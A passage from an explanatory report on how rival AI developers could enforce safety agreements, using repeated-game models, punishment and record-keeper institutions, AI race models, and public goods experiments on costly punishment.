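B is most tempted to cheat C in the first round of A's suspension, when A will be away for two more. If B cheats then, it is suspended for the next three rounds. It loses about 1.73 from missing C's reports in all three rounds and about 2.53 from missing A's reports in the third, when A would have been back. The total loss of about 4.27 slightly exceeds the gain of 4 from cheating, so B stays honest.

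| Length of suspension | Loss from cheating both partners (has to exceed 8) | B's loss from cheating C while A is out (has to exceed 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 2 rounds | 9.19 | 4.69 |
| 3 rounds | 12.14 | 4.27 |
| 4 rounds | 14.36 | 3.95 |
| For good | 21 | 3 |

Only a suspension of two or three rounds passes both tests. One round is too short to deter A, and with four or more, A is away so long that B stops caring about its return. If cheating gained 5 instead of 4, no length would work.

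Early forgiveness is less of a worry here than under a general breakdown, because C loses only 1 a round during a suspension and so has little to gain by cutting it short. Maggi similarly argues that the more unbalanced a relationship is, the less the stronger side suffers from punishing and the less reason it has to negotiate an end to the punishment.

### Paying the partner that gains less

B could also make its exchange with A hold without C by paying A 1 a round. The exchange would then be worth 2 a round to A, so A would lose 6 by cheating. B would keep 5 a round, so it would lose 15 by cheating and gain 5, including the payment it withholds.

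Payments are limited because the payer can stop paying. Maggi shows that they are an imperfect substitute for joint enforcement, because a payment large enough to balance the relation fully also tempts the payer to keep it. Joint enforcement also does better than payments in the example. Without payments or third parties, the exchanges hold only if a developer gains at most 3 by cheating. That limit rises to about 9.4 with payments, and to 10.5 if a breach permanently ends both of the cheat's exchanges.

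That last figure depends on the permanent threat, which developers may not believe. A two-round suspension, the best in the table, works only for gains up to about 4.6. So paying may well be the better method if the developers can agree on a price.

### What third parties have to know

C can punish A only if it finds out what A did to B. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) studies how this information reaches people who were not involved. The paper was inspired by the private judges who settled disputes between merchants at medieval fairs.

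In the model, two traders who deal honestly earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β. If both cheat, both get 0. Traders keep changing partners, so a victim may never meet the cheater again. Instead, the cheater's next partner punishes it by cheating in return, and the cheater must deal honestly in that exchange to clear its record.

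This works if traders gain nothing by cheating or by refusing punishment. Cheating gains a trader an extra α − 1 now but loses it 1 + β in the next round, so it is not worthwhile if *d*(1 + β) ≥ α − 1. A cheat could also refuse its punishment by cheating again. It would avoid losing β now but face the same punishment a round later, so refusing is not worthwhile if *d* ≥ β/(1 + β). With α = 2 and β = 1, both conditions require a *d* of at least 0.5, however rarely any two traders meet.

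Milgrom and colleagues give two reasons why a trader who lost nothing would punish a cheat. First, punishing is profitable in this game, because it means cheating someone who has to accept it. Second, a trader who doesn't punish a cheat becomes liable to punishment by their next partner. The second reason also applies to boycotts and suspensions, which bring the punisher no profit.

All of this assumes that traders know each other's records. Milgrom and colleagues find that all traders cheat at every opportunity if they know only about their own dealings, never meet the same partner twice and cannot influence how later partners treat them.

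The economist Michihiro Kandori, in his work on community enforcement (1989, 1992), found that some communities can do without shared records. Each trader who is cheated starts cheating everyone they meet, and the cheating spreads until it eventually reaches the trader who began it. Fear of setting this off keeps traders honest. But Milgrom and colleagues report that Kandori himself considered such arrangements "brittle", because even a minor disturbance can end honest trade for everybody. Among AI developers, the equivalent would be the blunt threat of a general return to racing.

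Kandori also showed that traders need at least two rounds of each partner's history. With only one round, C might learn that B sent A nothing but could not tell whether B was cheating A or punishing A for an earlier breach.

### A record-keeper instead of universal knowledge

A community doesn't need to keep everyone informed about everything if it has a trusted record-keeper to ask. In the main model of Milgrom and colleagues, traders can pay the record-keeper a fee *Q* before a deal to find out whether their partner has any unpaid judgments. If the partner then cheats, the victim can pay *C* to bring a complaint. The record-keeper investigates and awards damages, but cannot force anyone to pay. If the cheat doesn't pay, the record-keeper records this, and honest traders then refuse to deal with the cheat.

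The damages must be at least α − 1, the amount the cheat gained, and at least *C*, or the victim would not complain. They must also be no more than (1 − *Q*)*d*/(1 − *d*), the value of the cheat's future trade after fees, or the cheat would give up that trade instead of paying.

These conditions are less strict than one might expect. Milgrom and colleagues give an example in which a cheat earns seven times as much as an honest trader, the fee takes a third of the profit from honest trade, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost. The cheat must then pay six times the profit from honest trade, and the half that reaches the victim just covers the complaint. Honest trade survives if *d* is at least 0.9.

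The fee also solves a free-rider problem. Checking a partner's record helps everyone else by deterring cheating, so each trader would rather leave it to others. To prevent this, the record-keeper hears complaints only from traders who checked first. If nobody cheats, nobody pays for a complaint or a judgment, and the only running cost is *Q*.

An outside evaluator is the obvious candidate to serve as record-keeper for AI developers. The embedded evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggest would reveal a developer's progress to its rival. A record-keeper would also have to decide whether a developer broke its promise and tell the developers that were not harmed. It could not simply pass on accusations, because some might be false. B has little reason to accuse A falsely, because B would lose 6 a round, but C would lose only 1 and might like to see a rival in trouble.

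### Record-keepers that fail or get shut out

A record-keeper may be dishonest. Milgrom and colleagues consider one that threatens to report an honest trader as a cheat unless the trader pays a bribe. Traders can resist if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand every time, because the record-keeper then gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee. In the example above, this works only if a cheat earns at most about 6.3 times as much as an honest trader, instead of 7. Milgrom and colleagues think it is probably harder to stop the record-keeper from taking bribes to hide a real offence. An evaluator that depends on one developer for its income would face a similar temptation.

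Honest mistakes also limit how long punishments should last. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, model a large community in which each member has a reputation score. One bad report cuts a member's score to zero, and *L* rounds of good reports restore it. If a fraction ε of reports are wrong and membership is stable, the share of members below full reputation at any time is 1 − (1 − ε)^*L*, even if nobody ever cheats. With 5% of reports wrong, that share is about 14% when recovery takes three rounds and 40% when it takes ten, and it would eventually reach 100% if punishment never ended.

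A developer might also refuse to let the record-keeper in. Maggi finds that this need not weaken enforcement if the institution announces the refusal and everyone treats it as they would a violation. A country that means to cheat then gains nothing by keeping the institution out, since it faces the full punishment either way.

Maggi attaches two conditions, and AI developers could easily fail both. First, others must be able to see the refusal, but a company that admits inspectors can still withhold some documents without anyone noticing. Second, a country must have no reason to refuse other than to escape punishment. A developer has another good reason, because an inspector who sees its unreleased models also sees its trade secrets. So an innocent developer may refuse, and the others have to decide whether to punish it as if it were guilty.

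### The threat needs something to withhold

In the example, C punishes A by withholding its reports only from A. Developers can rarely do this with safety work, because they all share its benefits.

The developers have to tie their safety promises to something else that they can withhold from one rival at a time. Norman and Trachtman's *The Customary International Law Game* lists overlapping relationships of this kind as one of the conditions that help states keep to unwritten rules. A state that would otherwise break a rule may keep it to protect its other dealings.

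Those other dealings have to be worth a lot. In the three-developer safety game, where each unit of spending returns 0.5 to every developer, a developer that stops spending gains 5 in every round. At *d* = 0.75, that adds up to 20, counting the present round. If B and C keep spending on safety but withhold their reports from A for as long as A spends nothing, A loses 21, which seems just enough to outweigh the gain.

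But A could gain another 8 by cheating both partners as it leaves, bringing its total gain to 28 against a loss of 21. The reports are worth enough to A to protect their own exchange, but not enough to protect safety spending as well. To protect both, they would have to be worth at least 9.3 a round to A instead of 7, even before accounting for the problem with long expulsions.

Incident reports are also awkward to withhold, because a developer that doesn't get them is more likely to repeat another developer's accident, and the others would share the damage. It would be better to withhold something a rival needs for its business but not for its safety, if AI developers have any such thing to offer each other.

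## Who pays for punishing a rule-breaker?

A targeted sanction spares the developers that keep an agreement, but whoever imposes it has to give something up. When a penalty deters a rule-breaker, all the others benefit, including those that did nothing to impose it. A developer can therefore keep the rule but leave the punishing to others, which makes it a second-order free rider. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) point out in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* that nobody punishes such a member, because it contributes to the public good. It ends up better off than the members that both contribute and punish.

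### How many enforcers does a penalty need?

In the three-developer safety game, A gains 5 by withholding its contribution of 10. Suppose B and C can each give up 1 to make A lose 3, for example by dropping a joint project that A needs more than they do. If only B does so, A is still 2 better off than if it had kept the rule. If both do, A loses 6 and ends up 1 worse off.

Neither B nor C can leave punishing A to the other here. If C makes it known that it won't punish, A stops spending, and C loses the 5 a round it gained from A's spending. Before A decides, it is worthwhile for C to be willing to give up 1 to protect that 5. But once A has withheld its money, punishing A brings none of it back, so giving up the 1 is worthwhile only for its effect on later rounds.

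Suppose a fourth developer, D, joins, and each unit of safety spending still returns 0.5 to each developer. If all four spend, each nets 10. A still gains 5 by withholding, and two enforcers are still enough to deter A.

| Developers that punish A | A's payoff | Each developer that punishes | Each developer that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | – | 5 |
| One | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Two | 9 | 4 | 5 |
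| Three | 6 | 4 | – |

B, C and D all want two of them to punish A, but each hopes the other two will do it. If all three therefore abstain, A goes unpunished.

In general, a penalty deters if

*m* × *e* × *k* ≥ *g*,

where *m* is the number of enforcers, *e* is what each of them spends, *k* is the damage that each unit of spending does, and *g* is the gain from breaking the rule. (If the two sides are equal, the rule-breaker is indifferent.) A more damaging penalty reduces the number of developers that have to act. At *k* = 5, one would be enough. A larger gain, such as a lead in the race, increases it.

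The problem is less severe if punishing costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose that B, C and D each decide in private whether to set aside 1 for punishment, and that A sees how many have done so before choosing whether to break the rule. Deterring A takes at least two contributors and is worth 5 to each of the three. A developer's contribution therefore matters only if exactly one of the other two also contributes. If each contributes with probability *q*, the chance of this is 2*q*(1 − *q*). A developer is indifferent when that chance equals the cost divided by the benefit, or 1/5, which gives a stable *q* of about 0.89. At least two of them then contribute about 96% of the time. If the cost rises to 2.4, this falls to 65%. A worse outcome is also possible, in which nobody contributes because a lone enforcer would waste its money.

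Henrich and Boyd (2001) report a similar limit in models of evolving populations. If punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment may spread at first, but it cannot exceed a modest frequency. In the example, a second enforcer benefits from joining the first, but a third would not.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

If D abstains, it saves 1 unit, and the others could cancel that saving by spending only a third of a unit to penalize D. But C would rather B spent it, and someone would have to spend a ninth of a unit to penalize C for not contributing. The amounts shrink at every level, but a developer still does better by leaving the penalty to someone else.

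Because the sums shrink, a small motive from outside the game may be enough to end the chain. A developer that would not give up 1 to protect its reputation might well give up 1/9.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this remedy in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) and called it a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who see a breach and let it pass. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt his simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). In it, 20 agents repeatedly get a chance to gain 3 points by doing something that takes 1 point from each of the others. Every other agent has the same chance of noticing, and one that notices can give up 2 points to take 9 from the offender. Agents with higher scores leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Because punishing lowers an agent's score, it dies out, and the norm almost always collapses.

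The metanorm also lets agents give up 2 points to deduct 9 from anyone who noticed a breach and ignored it. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm took hold every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that the norm usually collapses in the long run.

Punishing agents who ignore breaches eventually fails because of its early success. When everyone punishes, agents break the norm only if they are very unlikely to be noticed. In Galan and Izquierdo's mathematical version, each of the others must have less than about a 2.4% chance of noticing. An agent that sees such a breach and ignores it is just as unlikely to be noticed. Ignoring it saves 2 points but risks a 9-point penalty from each of 18 agents, so punishing is worthwhile only if each has more than about a 1.2% chance of noticing. Below that chance, lenient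 agents do better and multiply until breaking the norm becomes safe.

The norm lasts longer if breaking it is more tempting. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from breaking it from 3 to 10, agents took bigger risks, others noticed more of the breaches, and agents that failed to punish were easier to catch. The norm then held in almost all runs. It collapsed quickly when they cut both the penalty for not punishing and the loss to the agent imposing that penalty to a tenth. They consider these smaller values more realistic. For example, people may complain about a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they rarely criticize others for not complaining.

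Galan and Izquierdo also doubt that a metanorm can last unless agents that readily punish breaches are just as ready to punish those who let breaches go unpunished. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supports Axelrod's results and finds that the two tendencies need not be linked, so this question remains open.

An agreement among AI developers could have the same problem if breaches were rare and well hidden. But in Axelrod's model, a failure to punish is hard to notice only because the breach itself is hard to notice. If a record-keeper announced every breach it confirmed, all the developers would know who was supposed to punish it and who didn't.

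Boyd and Richerson (1992) examined strategies that punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them. Once nearly everyone follows such a strategy, a member that stops complying or stops punishing loses more than it saves. But these strategies can also sustain bad rules, as the paper's title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, indicates. The condition for deterrence above includes the gain from breaking a rule, but not whether the rule is good. If developers agreed to hide accidents from regulators, a penalty of 6 would deter any developer that stood to gain less than 6 by reporting them. The developers might enforce the rule on each other even if they all disliked it.

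### Punishing by refusing help

Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, proposed a penalty that saves the punisher resources. In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a public good and then have many chances to use their own resources to help one another. Those who didn't contribute lose their good standing, and the others keep their resources by refusing to help them.

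Suppose developers sometimes need help from each other, such as spare computing power during an outage, and that each time one helps, the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. If A spends nothing on safety, B and C refuse to help it. Each refusal deprives A of 3, as in the earlier example, but it also spares the refuser the loss of 1. Any developer that keeps helping A is worse off than those that punish it, so no developer has to be pressured to punish.

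Like Kandori's traders, developers would have to know whether a refusal to help was justified, because a developer that refuses to help a rival in good standing must lose its own standing. Otherwise nobody would help anyone.

The rule-breaker also has to need the help for a refusal to work as punishment. A leading developer with plenty of computing power may hardly notice one. If the relationship benefits both sides, the punisher also loses something by ending it, as when C gives up A's incident reports in the A-B-C example.

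### Paying in advance

With peer punishment, each member decides after a breach whether to take on the burden of punishing it. With pool punishment, members pay beforehand into a common fund or body that penalizes rule-breakers. Perc (2012) explains in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* that everyone can see who has paid into a fund even before a breach, so the fund can penalize members who haven't. Under peer punishment, nobody can tell which members would punish a breach until one happens. Perc cites work by Karl Sigmund and colleagues (2010), who found that pool punishment can prevail over peer punishment if it also penalizes members who don't contribute.

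In the safety game, suppose that every developer owes the fund a fee *f* each round, and that the fund also does 3 of damage for each unit it spends. A developer that withholds both its safety spending and its fee gains 5 + *f*. With *N* developers, the others' fees pay for a penalty of 3(*N* − 1)*f*. The penalty is large enough if

3(*N* − 1)*f* ≥ 5 + *f*.

The minimum fee each developer must pay falls from 1 with three developers to 0.63 with four and 0.45 with five. Under peer punishment, by contrast, adding a fourth developer gave each of the others a chance to abstain from punishing.

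The fund also has to deal with developers that spend on safety but skip the fee. Perc simulated this on a grid of players who copy neighbours with higher earnings. Some contribute to the public good and pay a fee of 1, some contribute but skip the fee, and some do neither. In one set of runs, players who skipped only the fee paid half the full fine. With a full fine of 1.99, skipping the fee cost slightly less than paying it, and the players who paid it died out. At 2.01, skipping it cost slightly more, and the contributors who skipped it died out.

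Perc concludes that second-order free riders, who contribute but skip the fee that funds punishment, endanger the fund more than defectors do. Under the right conditions, the fund stayed solvent with up to half the players defecting, but never while even a few second-order free riders survived. These free riders survive only if the fine is too small, in which case they do better than the players who pay the fee and eventually take their place.

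Under pool punishment, members owe the fund its fee even in years without a breach, whereas peer punishment costs nothing if the threat of it deters everyone. The fund also needs a way to collect from a developer that will pay neither the fee nor the fine. In Perc's model, the fines fall on free riders automatically, even when the fund is in deficit. He suggests that a real institution might survive a deficit through loans or lobbying, but a new body set up by a few rival companies might not be able to count on either.

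### Taking turns

Developers could also share the duty to punish. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a lottery after each round picks some of the cooperators in a group to split the cost of fining every defector. Punishing is expensive in this model because the punishers together pay as much as the defectors lose.

When players meet at random, the group ends up with either full cooperation or full defection, depending on how many cooperate at the start. Full defection is always easier to reach. Players on a grid do better. In one set of simulations, cooperators merely coexisted with defectors if nobody punished, and they lost if all of them always punished, because punishing reduced their own payoffs too much. They won if a random half punished.

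In the four-developer example, a rota could name which two of the other three developers have to punish A. Each of the two would then know that the penalty fails without it, just as B and C did when there were only three developers. Over many breaches, each of the three would lose an average of two thirds of a unit per breach.

The model assumes that players punish when the lottery picks them, so it shows how to make the burden bearable but not how to stop someone from shirking. A rota at least makes it obvious who shirked.

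Developers could instead promise to punish only if enough others do. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheaters collectively. A conditional promise would keep B from losing 1 on a penalty too small to deter A, but D could still abstain when B and C are enough to deter A without it.

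### Keeping punishers apart from free riders

Some models solve the second-order problem without penalising players who fail to punish. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) simulates grids of 160,000 to 9 million players who interact only with close neighbours. Defectors spread at first and leave scattered islands of cooperators. Within an island, punishers and non-punishers earn the same because there is nobody to punish, and they soon separate into clusters by chance. Each cluster then faces the defectors alone. If the fine is large enough, the punishers spread, while the non-punishers disappear because they no longer have punishers nearby to protect them.

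This is probably the least useful of the solutions for AI, because the leading developers are few and all compete with one another. Helbing and colleagues confirm that punishers lose out if everyone can interact with everyone. The fund's basic requirement, that the fine for skipping the fee exceed the fee, applies with or without a grid.

### When punishing is profitable

The second-order problem disappears if the punisher gains more than it loses by punishing, as do the traders described by Milgrom and colleagues, who punish a cheat by cheating it in return. Rivals in a race may also gain from punishing each other. Suppose that B gives up 1 to take 3 from A, and that B and C each gain 1.5 of the business A loses. B is then 0.5 better off by punishing A, whatever C does. The same is true for C, so both will punish A without encouragement.

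B and C will penalize A whether or not it broke a rule, and if penalizing A is profitable, so is penalizing B or C. If each developer penalizes both rivals, it pays 2, loses 6 to their penalties and gains 6 in business from them, so all three end up 2 worse off. The agreement therefore has to restrain its enforcers rather than motivate them. A fine of more than 0.5 for each unjustified penalty would remove the incentive, but somebody has to judge which penalties are justified.

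*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) models a different kind of abuse, in which defectors pay to punish cooperators. It again uses a grid of players, with the same costs and fines for both sides. When contributions were productive enough for cooperation to survive without punishment, the abuse did almost no harm. When cooperation depended on punishment, it did harm only if punishing cost little relative to the fine. At somewhat higher costs, cooperators who punish took over the whole grid, but at very high costs the defectors won.

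This happens because defectors have a second-order free-rider problem too. Punishing cooperators lowers a defector's own payoff, so defectors who don't punish outcompete those who do. The non-punishing defectors form a thin layer around clusters of punishing cooperators and shield them from the defectors who would punish them. A small number of AI developers could not form such a layer, so only part of the finding applies to them. The finding does suggest that some loss to the punisher is useful, because it discourages punishment without good reason.

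### Punishment that slows the punisher

In a race, a developer that punishes a rival may lose time itself. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added this effect to the race model described earlier, in which unsafe developers move faster than safe ones but risk losing everything. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but this slows both of them.

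Strong punishment helps in this model even if it slows the punisher as much as the unsafe developer. If it stops them both, the unsafe developer can never reach the prize, and punishers prevail over unsafe developers wherever society would be better off with safe development. Weaker punishment that slows both equally works only when the risk of disaster is fairly high. In an ordinary public goods game, however, punishment has to harm its target much more than it harms the punisher.

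Even when the risk is low enough to be worth taking, punishment that hurts the rule-breaker a lot and the punisher little pushes developers towards safety. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

The second-order problem also appears in the race. While every developer is safe, those that would punish a breach do no better than those that wouldn't, so the number of punishers can fall by chance. Unsafe developers then take over until punishers drive them out, and the cycle repeats.

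A developer can reward a safe rival by slowing itself to speed the rival up, for instance by lending it staff. This helps against unsafe development only if the rival gains more speed than the helper loses. Rewards have the same weakness as punishment, because developers that accept help without giving any always do better than those that give it. Developers that give rewards so remain rare, though they help safe behaviour to spread. Han and colleagues consider rewards the safer choice while nobody knows how risky a technology is, because rewards avoid over-regulation, but they favour punishment if the risk is clearly high.

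These results come from races between two developers, where the punisher has no other rival to worry about. With three developers, the punisher also has to compete with the third. Suppose that A is unsafe and moves at speed 1.5, while B and C are safe and move at speed 1. Suppose also that a developer can slow A by 1 but slows itself by 0.3 in doing so. Han and colleagues use these values for efficient punishment.

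| Who slows A | A's speed | B's speed | C's speed | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | A |
| B alone | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | C |
| B and C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | B and C tie |
| An outside body | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | B and C tie |

If C weren't in the race, B would win by punishing A. With C in the race, B loses if C abstains, because C wins if B punishes A and A wins if B doesn't. If C punishes A, B does better to abstain and win outright than to join in and share the prize. C faces the same choice, so neither has any reason to punish if it cares only about winning, and A wins. In the safety game, a second-order free rider avoided only the loss from punishing, but here it can also take the lead.

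An outside body can slow a rule-breaker without falling behind, since it isn't racing. It still needs money, and if the developers provide it, they are back to paying into a fund. A fee they all pay has one clear advantage over peer punishment, which is that no developer falls behind for enforcing the rule.

### Developers that never commit

The same researchers later modelled punishing only developers that break a promise. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can agree to be safe before a race begins, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that then cuts corners faces punishment from either its partner or an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations. The partner slows itself down if it does the punishing, but not if an institution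 does. A developer that never commits can cut corners without penalty.

When the risk is low enough to be worth taking, developers that openly refuse to commit prevail. At intermediate risk, developers that commit and punish broken promises prevail. At high risk, developers mostly stay safe without any agreement. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers commit and then cheat rather than openly refuse, so broken promises need an effective penalty.

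Refusing to commit to safety fails at intermediate risk because committed developers act safely only with others that have committed. They cut corners with a developer that refuses, so it gains no advantage over them, while two committed developers both benefit from safety. With Han and colleagues' standard values and unsafe development 1.5 times as fast as safe development, two safe developers each earn about 51 a round. Two unsafe developers each earn about 31 if the risk of disaster is 60%, but about 62 if it is 20%. Developers therefore do better by committing at 60% risk and by refusing at 20%.

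The results are similar whether the partner or an institution punishes the rule-breaker. A weaker institutional penalty reduces over-regulation where developers have no option to commit, but it also improves safety less at intermediate risk. Han and colleagues leave the institution's own costs for future work.

The model therefore provides fairly strong support for voluntary agreements between two developers, provided that breaking them has consequences. It provides weaker support for agreements among three or more. Han and colleagues expect the same broad lessons to hold with more players, but they leave commitments among several developers for future work. In their model, developers meet in pairs, so one can be safe with a rival that committed and unsafe with a rival that refused. A real developer racing against both at once would have to choose. For example, A and B might promise each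 other to develop safely while C refuses. If A and B stay safe, C gets ahead without breaking any promise. If they cut corners to keep up with C, they break their promise to each other.

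## What happens in group experiments when members can punish each other?

In experiments played for real money, people usually contribute more to a public good when they can punish each other. But they often end up with less money, because each punishment costs both the person who imposes it and the person who receives it. Nearly all the experiments use peer punishment, and members see what the others contributed before deciding whether to punish.

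### Why contributions fall when nobody can punish

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 experiments without punishment. In all of them, a player earned the most in any one round by contributing nothing. Players still contributed 40% to 60% of their money on average in the first rounds. By the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing, and many of the others gave almost nothing.

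Pure selfishness doesn't explain the decline, because purely selfish players would have given nothing from the start. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to the many conditional cooperators who want to give somewhat less than everyone else. Suppose everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round, then 80% of the others' average contribution in the previous round. Contributions fall to about 4 tokens in the fifth round and 1.3 in the tenth, even though nobody is a pure free rider.

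Without punishment, a conditional cooperator who resents free riding can respond only by giving less, which also hurts the members who contribute. The threat in the repeated safety game works the same way. In laboratory experiments, giving less in response to free riding usually leads to most people giving nothing.

### What changes when members can punish

Fehr and Gächter put 112 students in groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to invest in a common project, which paid each of the four 0.4 tokens for every token invested. A member lost 0.6 tokens on each token they invested, while the group gained 0.6. Each member earned 20 tokens in a round if nobody invested and 32 if everyone invested everything.

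The students played ten rounds like this and ten with a second stage. In that stage, they saw what each member had given and could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, and later points cost more, so assigning ten cost 30 tokens in total. Forty students stayed in the same group throughout, while the other 72 joined a new, randomly chosen group every round.

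Players never learned who had punished, and they could not track each other's contributions from one round to the next. If all the players were selfish, none would punish in the last round, because they would gain nothing by it. Everyone could foresee this, so none would punish in the round before either, and so on back to the first round. By this reasoning, the second stage should have made no difference.

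| Groups | Punishment possible? | Mean contribution, all rounds (out of 20) | Mean contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Changing | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of the students contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. When the rounds with punishment came second, contributions jumped in the first round with punishment, so students must have expected the others to punish. In groups whose members changed, punishment stopped contributions from declining, but they never settled at a common level.

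Members mostly punished those who gave less than the rest. For each token a member gave below the others' average, the others assigned about 0.42 more punishment points in fixed groups and 0.24 more in changing ones. Giving more than average had no clear effect on punishment. In fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the average received 6.8 points, enough to make free riding unprofitable. For example, if three members give 17 tokens each, the fourth earns 30.2 by also giving 17. If it gives nothing, it earns 40.4 before punishment, but 6.8 points cut that to 12.9.

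Members who were punished after giving less than all their tokens usually gave more in the next round. In fixed groups, they did so in 89% of 125 cases, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens. In changing groups, they did so in 78% of cases, and the average increase was 3.8 tokens.

Some students in changing groups might have punished others in case they met them again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions of 24 students each in which no two players met twice. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the other changing groups. High contributors did most of the punishing, and some people punished even in the last round.

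Fehr and Gächter think the main motive is anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 when the rest had given 14 to 18, and to rate their anger from 1 to 7. The median rating was 6, but only 4 when the rest had given 3 to 7. Anger may explain why people punish when they don't profit from it, but angry people may not judge carefully how much punishment is enough.

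### Does the group end up better off?

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment with students, groups that could punish earned roughly 40% less in the first round than groups that could not. Punishment raised earnings from the fourth round in groups with fixed membership, and from the ninth in groups whose membership changed. By the tenth round, the gains were about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for changing ones. A group has to carry out some punishment to show that the threat is real before it can profit from the higher contributions.

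The best overall estimate comes from a much larger experiment, reported in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and the price of punishment. They ran each version with and without punishment, for a total of 360 conditions. They used a first wave of 320 conditions mostly to find patterns, then a second wave of 40 new ones, with 8 to 12 groups in each, to test whether the patterns held.

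Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. Alsobay and colleagues scale earnings so that 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes.

| | Earnings without punishment | Earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, average | 0.71 | 0.63 |
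| Second wave, average | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Second wave, where punishment did most harm | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Second wave, where it did most good | 0.63 | 0.81 |

On average, punishment made groups slightly poorer, although the loss in the second wave was small enough that it could be due to chance. Contributions also rose much less than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. One likely reason is that these players already gave about three quarters of their money without punishment, compared with 38% in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, so they had less room to give more.

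Results vary greatly around this average from one setting to another, and people are bad at predicting them. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast the results of the second wave. The researchers' own statistical model, which used only the first wave and each group's earnings without punishment, explained about half the variation. None of the 553 people did better than the model, and the academics' average forecast was hardly better than assuming the same result everywhere. A single famous experiment is therefore probably an unreliable guide to what will happen in a new setting.

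### Punishing people who contribute more

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports one experiment run with 1,120 students in 16 cities, adapted from a design Fehr and Gächter used in 2002. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each member again received 20 tokens a round and earned 0.4 tokens for every token the group put into the project. Each token a member spent on punishment took 3 from the target.

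Students in every city studied punished free riders to a fairly similar degree. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they themselves had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in some other cities students punished high contributors as harshly as free riders.

| City | Mean contribution without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment |
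|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment did not significantly change contributions. Earlier experiments with comparable designs in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase, so the usual result partly reflects where researchers ran their experiments.

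Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of cooperators (rank correlation −0.90). Free riders in these cities also responded less to punishment, which is understandable, since someone who expects to be penalised either way has little reason to give more. However, contributions in the first round, before anyone had punished, were already lower in the cities that later had more antisocial punishment.

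Revenge is one likely motive for punishing cooperators. Students who were punished in one round punished cooperators more heavily in the next, and this effect was clear in seven cities. They didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess it was probably someone who had given a lot. Other students may have wanted to finish ahead of their group, as companies in a race would.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal punishment complements good formal enforcement rather than replacing it. The evidence is a correlation across a few countries, and all the players were undergraduates, so it does little to explain why any one group behaves as it does.

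### When the target can hit back

Anonymity protects punishers from direct retaliation. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) removed that protection by having 104 people play in pairs. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another. In each round, a player could cooperate (pay 1 unit to give the partner 2, or 3 in a second version), defect (gain 1 unit and make the partner lose 1), or punish (pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4). In a control group, players could only cooperate or defect.

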